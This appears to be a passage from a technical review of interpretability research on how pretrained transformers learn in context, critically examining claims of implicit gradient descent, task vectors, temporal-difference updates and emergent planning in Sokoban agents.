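The transformers discussed so far were trained on synthetic tasks that required them to learn in context. Pretrained language models are trained only to predict text, yet they can also pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that this is an implicit form of fine-tuning, which ordinarily means training a finished model further on new examples. In their account, the attention layers turn the examples in the prompt into changes to the model's weights and apply them while processing the question.

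The claim goes further than von Oswald's result for a single attention layer, because in Dai's account the gradient step improves the transformer itself rather than a small linear model that exists only in the activations. Two years later, *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) said it was still debated how far pretrained transformers implement gradient descent.

### The algebra and the measurements

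Dai and colleagues start from the correspondence between gradient descent and linear attention described earlier. Gradient descent adds $\sum_i e_i x_i^\top$ to the weights of a linear layer with inputs $x_i$, where $e_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on example $i$, multiplied by minus the learning rate. For a new input $x$, this changes the output by $\sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x)$, which is linear attention with values $e_i$. They then apply the same step in reverse. Without a softmax, attention adds up the contributions of the question's own tokens and of the example tokens $x'_i$ separately, so its output for a query $q$ is

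$$\Big(W_{\text{zero}} + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top\Big)\,q$$

Here $W_{\text{zero}}\,q$ is the output with no examples in the prompt, and $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. So the examples have the same effect as an extra weight matrix.

The derivation leaves out the softmax, which the GPT models use. Softmax weights sum to 1, so adding examples also reduces the attention on the question's own tokens, and $W_{\text{zero}}$ would not stay fixed. A more basic gap is that the extra matrix need not come from a gradient. In gradient descent, $e_i$ depends on the error on example $i$. In the language model, the value $W_V x'_i$ takes its place. Dai and colleagues call this value a "meta-gradient" by analogy, but the algebra does not require it to depend on an error.

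The case for the claim therefore depends on their experiments, which used two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six text-classification datasets. They compared each model when it had up to 32 examples in its prompt to the same model after fine-tuning on those examples. Fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce keys and values, and it took one step per example, in the order the examples appeared in the prompt.

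| Measure, averaged over datasets | 1.3B | 2.7B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrects | 86% | 89% | – |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention weights within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

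The first measure can be high even for two quite different methods, because they will often correct the same answers if one of them is right most of the time. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the smaller model answered 92.7 per cent of all questions correctly with examples in the prompt, so an overlap of 92 per cent is unsurprising. The measure also leaves out questions that prompting gets right and fine-tuning gets wrong. These make up at least a sixth of the SST2 questions, since fine-tuning answered only 73.9 per cent correctly.

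Dai and colleagues also built a version of attention with momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier values to the output. In models with 350 million parameters, it raised average accuracy on six prompted tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. They take this as support for the gradient interpretation. But the extra term also gives recent tokens more weight, and they note that earlier work had already found this helpful in language modelling.

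### Flawed measures and an untrained baseline

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that the similarity of attention outputs can be high for changes that have nothing in common. The cause is that Dai and colleagues scaled each output to length 1 before subtracting. Let $z$ be the output without examples, and let $r$ and $r'$ be two unrelated changes, orthogonal to $z$ and to each other, with $\sqrt3$ times the length of $z$. Both $z + r$ and $z + r'$ are then twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the changes point along $r - z$ and $r' - z$, which share the term $-z$. Their cosine similarity is

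$$\frac{(r-z)^\top(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert} = \frac14$$

That is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, Deutch's average for fine-tuning fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The measure for attention weights compared the weights themselves, which were already similar before fine-tuning, so Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the weights instead.

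They then applied the corrected measures to transformers with random weights. These networks have not acquired in-context learning, so any similarity they show cannot come from a learned algorithm. The table shows the results averaged over five datasets.

| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, with trained embeddings and normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
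| Fully random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, which is true for attention outputs. The similarity there is therefore not evidence of learned gradient descent. For attention weights, the trained model has the higher average score, although the fully random model roughly matches it on two of the five datasets.

They also point out that information flows differently in prompting and fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, each layer's output depends only on the layers below it, but in fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer passes back through all the layers above it. They therefore tried a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns only from its own error. Averaged over six datasets, this raised the similarity to prompting from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs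 and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights. The scores are still low, and part of the gain may come from the variant's larger gradients.

These objections apply to the claim that a language model fine-tunes itself. They don't settle whether the language model fits a small inner model, as the linear attention layers do. The gradient of a linear model can be computed without information from higher layers. Deutch and colleagues stress that the two lines of work use "gradient descent" to mean different things.

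### Sensitivity to the order of examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared prompting with plain gradient descent on the pretrained model's own parameters. One of their objections, as Deutch and colleagues summarise it, is that a language model's answers depend on the order of the examples in its prompt, while a gradient step on all the examples at once does not, because it adds up their gradients.

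Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can take the examples one at a time, as Dai's fine-tuning did, and that their order can then affect the result. With the earlier points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, the model $y = wx$, a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step on both points gives $w = 0.8$ in either order. Separate steps give 0.72 if $(1, 2)$ comes first and 0.74 if it comes second.

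Order sensitivity therefore rules out full-batch gradient descent but not sequential gradient descent. It could still help test the sequential kind, which predicts the size of the effect and which order should give the higher answer. In this example, the gap between the two orders is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so order should matter only slightly when the learning rate is small. If swapping two examples greatly changed a language model's answers, a small-step update rule would be a poor explanation.

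### A prompt as a low-rank weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived a result like Dai's that does not require removing the softmax. A transformer block consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. Let $W$ be the feed-forward network's first weight matrix, $a$ the attention layer's output for a question without the context, and $a_C$ its output with the context. If we leave out the context and change $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, where

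$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

the block's output is the same as it was with the context. This holds because $\Delta W\,a = W(a_C - a)$, so $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$. The matrix $\Delta W$ is the product of one column and one row, which gives it rank 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero matrix. It is also the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries. The formula is for a block without skip connections. With them, the result needs an additional vector update.

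For example, let $W$ double the second coordinate and leave the first unchanged. If the context moves the attention output from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and both routes give $(1,2)$.

$\Delta W$ depends on the question, because $a$ and $a_C$ do. The same context therefore generally requires a different weight change for each question, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all questions.

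Dherin and colleagues also add the context one token at a time and write the resulting changes to $W$ as gradient descent. This is always possible. Suppose that each step adds some matrix $G_i$ to the weights. With a step size $h$, define the loss for that step as

$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W)$$

Its gradient is $-G_i/h$, so one gradient descent step adds exactly $G_i$. The same construction works if $G_i$ is random noise or makes the model's answers worse. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that their identity holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network. So an untrained network's response to a prompt also counts as "gradient descent" in this sense.

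Showing that training installed a learning algorithm requires a loss defined independently of the implicit weight updates, such as the error on the examples in the prompt. The updates should reduce this loss in a trained network but not in a random one. Dherin and colleagues partly address this, though not for language models trained on text. They show that, with suitably chosen weights, a linear attention layer's implicit update equals a gradient step on least squares. They also report that the implicit updates track those of fine-tuning in transformers that learn linear functions.

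A more direct test would check whether an example's influence depends on the model's error on it, as it does in gradient descent. If a language model learns this way, an example should hardly change its later answers when the model already gives the label a high probability, and should change them more when that probability is low. A mechanism that simply copies labels would use both kinds of example.

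### Copying and task summaries

Two other mechanisms could explain much of what language models do with examples. The first is induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it, making B more likely after "A B … A". According to Dai and colleagues' summary, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads drive in-context learning. The second is function vectors, also called task vectors, which are compact summaries of a task. Deutch and colleagues credit two 2023 papers, one by Todd, Li and colleagues and one by Hendel, Geva and Globerson, with the idea that a model compresses its examples into such a vector, which then steers the model to perform the task.

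Given the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →", a head that matches only the arrow would copy Paris or Tokyo. A vector that represents "capital of" would let the model retrieve Rome from what it learned in pretraining. In the second case, the examples only identify the task, and the model does not have to fit anything to them. Researchers call this task recognition, as opposed to learning a new relation between inputs and outputs.

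Some evidence suggests that recognition matters on tasks like Dai's. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) that examples can improve performance even when their labels are random. Random labels still show a model which words count as answers, though they cannot teach it which reviews are positive. Four of Dai's six datasets are sentiment tasks, by Deutch's count, so part of the gain on those four may come from recognition.

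Activation patching provides causal evidence. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and measure how the second run's output changes. If the copied activations encode the task, the second run should behave as though it had received the first prompt.

### Patching the graph behind a random walk

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, used patching to test whether Llama-3.1-8B infers a structure behind its prompt or only copies transitions it has seen. Each prompt was a random walk over 16 ordinary nouns arranged in a graph, either a 4×4 grid or a ring. The model had to predict the next word, which was always a neighbour of the current one. Park and colleagues had earlier found that the model's accuracy rises sharply as the walk gets longer, while its activations come to resemble the graph. Arditi argued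 in 2026 that induction heads fully explain the rise in accuracy.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues paired prompts that ended on the same word, one from each graph. They copied the activations at the last position from the first graph's run into the second's and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the word's neighbours in the first graph. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means the preference matched the first run's. Across 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts, the average score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

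Kowalyshyn and colleagues also looked separately at edges of the first graph that had not appeared in the second prompt. The model's scores for neighbours along these edges, relative to neighbours in the competing graph, rose from −2.8 with patching at layer 16 to 0.5 at layer 26 and 2.0 at layer 30. They take this as evidence that the activations carry more than the transitions observed in that prompt.

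However, the edges were missing only from the second prompt. The activations came from the first, and a walk of 1,400 tokens usually includes every edge of its graph many times. Induction heads could have found the right neighbours in the first run, and patching would have copied their answer into the second. The near-perfect score at layer 30 is also weak evidence about the mechanism, because hardly any of the network's 32 layers remain after it. A stronger test would remove one edge from both walks and check whether the model still predicts it from the rest of the grid.

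Steering gave more specific evidence of a summary. The team averaged activations over 1,000 prompts from each graph, subtracted the ring average from the grid average, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations in new ring prompts. Adding five times the difference moved the model's preference 45 per cent of the way to the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it 2 per cent, and a vector computed from shuffled graph labels had almost no effect. The model therefore has a direction in its activations that influences which graph its predictions follow, much as a function vector would. Predictions of neighbours missing from the prompt were considerably harder to steer.

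Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and structural inference operate together, but their geometric evidence for structural inference is mixed. When a prompt combined both graphs, one set of directions in the activations resembled the grid and a separate set resembled the ring, which they consider hard to explain by copying. But on their measure of whether neighbouring words have similar activations, where lower is better, the ring's score worsened from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 in long ones. They also had not yet switched off individual heads, which would test the induction account directly. The interventions provide evidence about how the model represents the graph it has identified, but not about any rule by which each new transition updates that representation.

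### A few directions that carry the relation

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested how much of a model's activations a task summary occupies. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of one of 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. They also made corrupted versions in which the examples no longer followed a consistent relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. At layer 30, they identified the 73 directions, out of 4,096, most closely related to the target outputs. For each question, they then copied different parts of the last token's activations from the intact run into the corrupted one.

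| Part copied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
| The 73 directions | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 directions | 40.0% |
| Everything | 65.5% |
| Intact prompt, for comparison | 66.0% |

The 73 directions restored 79 per cent of the lost accuracy, and the rest of the space restored none. In another experiment, the team inserted activations from a prompt with a different relation and checked whether the model's answer switched to that relation. It switched in 58.8 per cent of cases when they replaced only the learned directions. It switched in 2.3 per cent of cases with the same number of random directions and in 3.3 per cent with directions from an unrelated task, close to the 2.5 per cent without any intervention. The size of the intervention therefore cannot explain its effect.

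It is less clear that these directions represent the relation rather than the answer. The intact and corrupted runs used the same question, and the model may already have retrieved "Rome" by layer 30 of the intact run. Copying the directions from a prompt with a question about France into one with a question about Italy could distinguish the two. The model should output "Rome" if the directions represent the relation and "Paris" if they represent the answer.

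Tang and colleagues also measured how the position along these directions depends on the number of examples. Across prompts for the same relation, the position varied widely with one example, much less with four, and only slightly less again with ten. They interpret this as a progressively better estimate of the task. This is the closest their work comes to an update rule, but many procedures would produce the same narrowing, including averaging the evidence from each example. The patching results concern recognition, since the model knew most of these facts before it read the prompt.

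### Functions that the model cannot have seen

Task recognition is a less plausible explanation when every prompt contains a newly generated function. Akata and colleagues gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy examples of such a function and asked for its value at a new input. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel sets how strongly the values at nearby inputs are related. They did not intervene on the activations, so the results are purely behavioural.

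They compared the models with two statistical predictors. Gaussian-process regression with the correct kernel and noise level has the lowest expected error of any method. The nearest-neighbour rule predicts the value of the closest example. With more examples, the models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression and were well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

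Beating the nearest-neighbour rule is weak evidence here that the models learn from the examples. In the settings that Akata and colleagues state, the function values and the noise both have a variance of 0.001, so always answering zero gives an average error of 0.036. Copying a neighbour's value cannot improve on that, even if the neighbour has exactly the same input, because that value is noisy too. Someone who knew the function perfectly would have an average error of 0.025, so the useful range is between 0.025 and 0.036. Closeness to Gaussian-process regression within this range is better evidence of learning from the examples. On quickly varying functions, however, the models had lower errors than the regression after a few examples, which suggests that the regression was not always the best possible predictor.

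Akata and colleagues also looked for the kernels that made the models' predictions most probable. For functions of one input, these were kernels that produce rough functions. This is weak evidence that the models are biased towards rough functions, because such kernels allow a wider range of predictions. When the team applied the same analysis to Gaussian processes that they knew to be smooth, it again favoured rough kernels.

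Of the three 2026 studies, this one bears most directly on learning a new relation, but it does not identify an update rule. Gaussian-process regression with a fixed kernel predicts a weighted sum of the example values, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Gradient descent on a kernel model from zero also does this, and it reaches the same weights given enough steps and suitable regularisation. Researchers could measure the weight a language model gives to an example by changing that example's value slightly and recording how the model's answer changes. It would be evidence for an iterative rule if these weights did not depend on the example values and matched those of gradient descent after a particular number of steps better than those of Gaussian-process regression. Patching could then test whether successive layers carry out the rule's steps.

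## Value updates and plan revision inside a network's activations

Learning from rewards differs from regression because the learner isn't given the right answers. When an agent reaches a goal after many moves, the reward does not show how much each move contributed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning addresses this by using the learner's own estimates as targets. Some researchers argue that transformers perform TD updates in their activations while their weights stay fixed, unlike learned rules that change another agent's weights. Others have found that a recurrent network trained on a puzzle game builds and revises a plan in its hidden state.

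### How temporal-difference learning works

Let $V(s)$ be the estimated value of state $s$, meaning the total discounted reward that the agent expects from there. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, the TD error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and the update is $V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

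Suppose an agent moves from A to B to C and then finishes, with a reward of 1 for the last move only. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with all values starting at zero. In each pass, we compute the three errors from the old values and then update.

| Pass | Errors at A, B, C | New values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.45, 0.5 | 0, 0.23, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.88 |
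| Limit | 0, 0, 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

The effect of the reward moves back one state per pass.

TD learning changes only $V(s)$, so it is not gradient descent on the squared error. That error depends on $V(s')$ as well as $V(s)$, and a true gradient step would also lower $V(s')$ whenever $\delta$ is positive. The residual gradient method, which takes the true gradient step, would give C a value of 0.55 after the second pass instead of 0.75.

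### A transformer whose layers take TD steps

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) showed that a linear attention layer can perform one such pass. A vector of features $\varphi(s)$ describes each state, and $w^\top\varphi(s)$ estimates its value. Each token holds one move: the features of the state, the features of the next state multiplied by $\gamma$, and the reward.

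| Part of the layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Key | $\varphi(s_i)$, the features of the state |
| Value | $\delta_i$, the current TD error |
| Query | $\gamma\varphi(s_{j+1}) - \varphi(s_j)$, the discounted next state minus the current one |

The slot that initially holds the reward always contains the TD error under the current $w$, because the error equals the reward when $w = 0$ and each layer then updates it. (In the regression construction, the target slot held the remaining errors in the same way.) Over $n$ moves, each layer has the effect of

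$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i}\delta_i\,\varphi(s_i)$$

although $w$ itself never appears in the activations. A final token that contains only the features of a test state ends up with that state's value, with the sign reversed. With a separate feature for each state and $\alpha/n = 0.5$, three layers would reproduce the three passes in the first table.

To see whether training finds these weights, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer with the same weights in every layer. Each task was a ten-state chain with new random transition probabilities, rewards and features. The outer loop also used TD errors, but it trained the network only to output good value estimates, not to compute them in a particular way. After 4,000 tasks, the weights, averaged over 30 random seeds and rescaled, closely matched the construction. They did not match the residual gradient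 method, which the same architecture could also have implemented.

The result held, with some noise, for tasks based on CartPole, a simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart. It did not hold when all tasks shared the same features or transitions, perhaps because the weights could then store part of the answer.

As in the regression studies, the match was looser in less restricted networks. When each layer had its own weights, the outputs stayed close to those of TD learning, but the next state's part of the query weakened in deeper layers. A softmax version also produced similar values, but its outputs responded differently to changes in the test state's features unless the true values were a linear function of those features.

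The theory covers only one layer, which never uses the most distinctive part of TD learning, the estimated value of the next state. Starting from $w = 0$, the first TD error is just the reward, so the layer's step is the same as a gradient step in a regression that predicts immediate rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that, under symmetry assumptions, an averaged form of training cannot leave a certain set of weights once it has entered it. But they do not prove that training enters this set, which also contains the one-step residual gradient method. The evidence for TD learning therefore comes from the weights found in the deeper networks, which predict values for a fixed policy and do not choose actions.

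### Prediction errors in a language model

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, which was pretrained on text. They compared it with Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

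They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. They then looked for features whose activity rose and fell with the TD errors of a Q-learning program.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again to earn points. It played 100 games of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven. Llama scored well above chance, while the 8-billion-parameter version did not. Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than a model that considers only immediate rewards, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864 (lower is better).

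The difference between these two scores is small. Only the first choice in each episode can distinguish the models, because the second leads directly to the points. The short-sighted model gives each of the two possible first moves a probability of 50 per cent. If the scores cover the 2,300 first choices that Llama made itself, and the models predict the second choices equally well, Q-learning gave those first choices an average probability of only about 53 per cent.

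The best-matching feature, in block 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. It also jumped when the rewards or transitions changed partway through a game. Setting this feature to zero before each choice significantly lowered Llama's score and made its choices less like those of Q-learning. Fixing it at −10 weakened the correlations of later features with both Q-values and TD errors. As a control, Demircan and colleagues zeroed the feature least correlated with the TD error in the same block, and this did not make the choices less like Q-learning. But they did not select the control to be as active as the original feature, and removing a rarely active feature would do little harm whatever it represents.

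In the second task, Llama had to predict the next moves of 50 Q-learning agents from records of them navigating a 5×5 grid. Its predictions were better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones. Demircan and colleagues zeroed four features from block 40 or later, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. This significantly reduced Llama's accuracy, while zeroing control features from the same blocks had very little effect. An agent's TD errors tend to shrink as it learns, so a feature that merely tracks the length of the prompt would also correlate with them, which may explain part of the correlation.

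The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk over 15 words arranged in three tightly connected groups and predicted the next word. TD learning can still estimate how often the walk will visit each word, giving less weight to later visits. This table of expected visits is called the successor representation. Features in Llama correlated more strongly with it than with a simple table of transition probabilities (0.62 against 0.49). The gap was much larger for the corresponding error signals (0.60 against 0.18).

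These correlations do not show that Llama learned the representation by TD updates, since the representation can also be calculated directly from the transition probabilities. The correlation with TD errors could also come from a feature that only detects a word. If the estimates start at zero, the early TD error for a word mostly indicates whether the walk is currently at that word.

The intervention in this task lowered accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. The best possible accuracy is 25 per cent because every word has four neighbours. Correlations with the successor representation fell in later blocks, but correlations with the TD error soon recovered, so later blocks may be able to rebuild the TD error signal from other information.

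The interventions show that Llama uses these features, but the evidence is mostly that removing them does damage. If the features work as TD errors, raising one after a move should also make Llama more likely to repeat that move in the same state, lowering it should make Llama less likely to do so, and larger changes should have larger effects. Demircan and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not identified the circuit that computes the errors.

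### Scored examples and policy gradients

Policy gradient methods learn from rewards without estimating values. The simplest, REINFORCE, raises the probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward, usually after subtracting the average reward. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) relates this to prompts that give a model several earlier, scored answers to the same problem and a request for a better one.

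Their proof is a construction. Each token holds an answer's vector $y_i$ and its score $r_i$. The keys and queries read only the score, and the values contain only the answer, so a linear attention layer changes the hidden state $h$ to

$$h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,y_i$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $N$ is the number of answers. This equals a REINFORCE step on $h$ under two conditions: the scores must have their average subtracted, and the output layer must compare $h$ directly with each answer's vector.

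The first condition matters in practice. Suppose two answers have unrelated vectors and scores of 61 and 78. Subtracting the average changes the scores to −8.5 and 8.5, so the update makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely. With the raw scores, the update makes both answers more likely relative to answers that are not in the prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin used raw scores in their experiments. They do not claim that pretrained models contain the constructed weights.

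An experiment on five pretrained models tested whether the prompt raised the probability of high-scoring answers more than that of low-scoring ones. The rank correlation between an answer's score and the change in its log-probability was between 0.49 and 0.74 on DROP, a reading test, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Shuffling the scores reduced the correlation to about zero.

The description of this control doesn't say whether the correlation was computed with the shuffled scores or the original ones, and the result's meaning depends on which were used. The prompts list the answers from lowest to highest score, so a model that favours recent text would also produce a positive correlation. If the shuffled scores were used, such a model's correlation would fall to zero, whereas the output of a model that uses the scores should still correlate with them. If the original scores were used,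 the fall to zero suggests that the model does use the scores. A separate test on DROP is more helpful. The correlation was only 0.06 when the prompt contained no scores, which counts against a recency effect if the answers stayed in the same order.

Kaneko and Baldwin also found attention heads whose key-query products tracked the scores. Multiplying these heads' outputs by 1.5 strengthened the correlation between score and probability change by 15 to 23 per cent, and halving the outputs weakened it by 31 to 42 per cent. The same changes to random heads affected it by less than 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the heads help the model use scores, but many rules other than REINFORCE would also use scores.

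The direct comparison with REINFORCE is weaker. Kaneko and Baldwin fine-tuned each model for one step on the same eight answers and compared the resulting changes in log-probability with those caused by the prompt. The cosine similarity was above 0.45 for every model and task. But cosine similarity can be high whenever both methods raise most of the answers, even if they don't raise the same answers most. For example, changes of (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a similarity of 0.8. As in the earlier comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning, a baseline would help, such as a REINFORCE step on the same answers with shuffled scores.

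### A plan in the hidden state

A network that plans also makes step-by-step improvements, but to a sequence of future moves. Sokoban is a common test of planning. The player pushes boxes onto goal squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*) studied DRC, a Sokoban agent designed by Guez and colleagues. The agent is model-free, meaning that nobody gave it a planning algorithm or a model of how moves change the board. The researchers first probed its activations for concepts that a planner would need, then examined how plans formed in the activations. Finally, they intervened on the activations to change the plans and confirmed that this affected the agent's behaviour. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit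 from extra computation at test time, as one would expect if it used that computation to improve its plans.

They also report that the procedure strongly resembles a parallel bidirectional search, which explores several routes at once, working forwards from the start and backwards from the goal.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a convolutional recurrent network trained on Sokoban extends its plans. The network's hidden state consists of channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. Certain channels, called path channels, store future moves. The weights that connect these channels are small convolutional kernels, which apply the same calculation at every square. The kernels encode how each action changes position, so they contain part of a model of the game. They extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the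 goals.

The next example shows one plan revision. Its numbers are invented, and it leaves out the player's position. A box stands on square 1 of a row, with squares 2 and 3 to its right and a wall after square 3. The goal is two squares below square 2. One channel stores pushes to the right and another stores pushes down.

| Step | Right from 1 | Right from 2 | Right from 3 | Down from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
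| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both ends extend | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Forward plan meets the wall | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Negative value spreads back | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the forward plan continues to the right while the backward plan arrives from the goal below. At square 2, the push right is stronger than the push down. The wall then produces a negative value at square 3, and the kernel that extended the plan carries this value back to square 2, where it cancels the push right. The push down is now the strongest, so the plan keeps its first push and becomes right, down, down. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this pruning of the last few steps as a form of backtracking.

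### How the planning evidence compares

The Sokoban results combine probes, causal interventions and a partial reading of the weights, and Taufeeque and colleagues call their own reverse engineering partial. The evidence for gradient descent in a single linear attention layer is stronger because the trained weights match a complete construction.

The causal evidence is stronger, however, for the Sokoban networks than for deep softmax transformers trained on regression. The claim that those transformers take Newton-like steps rests mainly on matching errors layer by layer, and nobody has changed an intermediate estimate to see whether the later layers correct it. But the planning claim is less precise, because "bidirectional search" covers many different procedures, while Newton's iteration specifies exactly what the estimate should be after every step. One way to make it equally precise would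 be to write a small program with the proposed channels and kernels, run it beside the network, and compare the two plans after each internal step.

Planning also fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of mesa-optimisation better than regression does, because the network holds possible plans and discards parts of them. It is less clear whether the network has the explicit objective that the definition requires. The goals shape the plan, because backward extension starts from them, but a network could extend paths until they meet without scoring any plan.

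These findings do not establish how the networks plan on boards unlike those in training, but the mechanism suggests some predictions. Because a kernel works the same way at every square, it should still extend plans on a larger board. Longer plans would need more internal steps, so extra computation before the first move should help most on boards with long routes. Long dead ends may be harder for the networks to plan around. If a negative value halves with each square it moves back, only 6 per cent of it remains after four squares, too little to cancel a wrong turn made much earlier. Testing the agent on dead ends of increasing length, while recording the path channels, would show whether its plans fail in this way.
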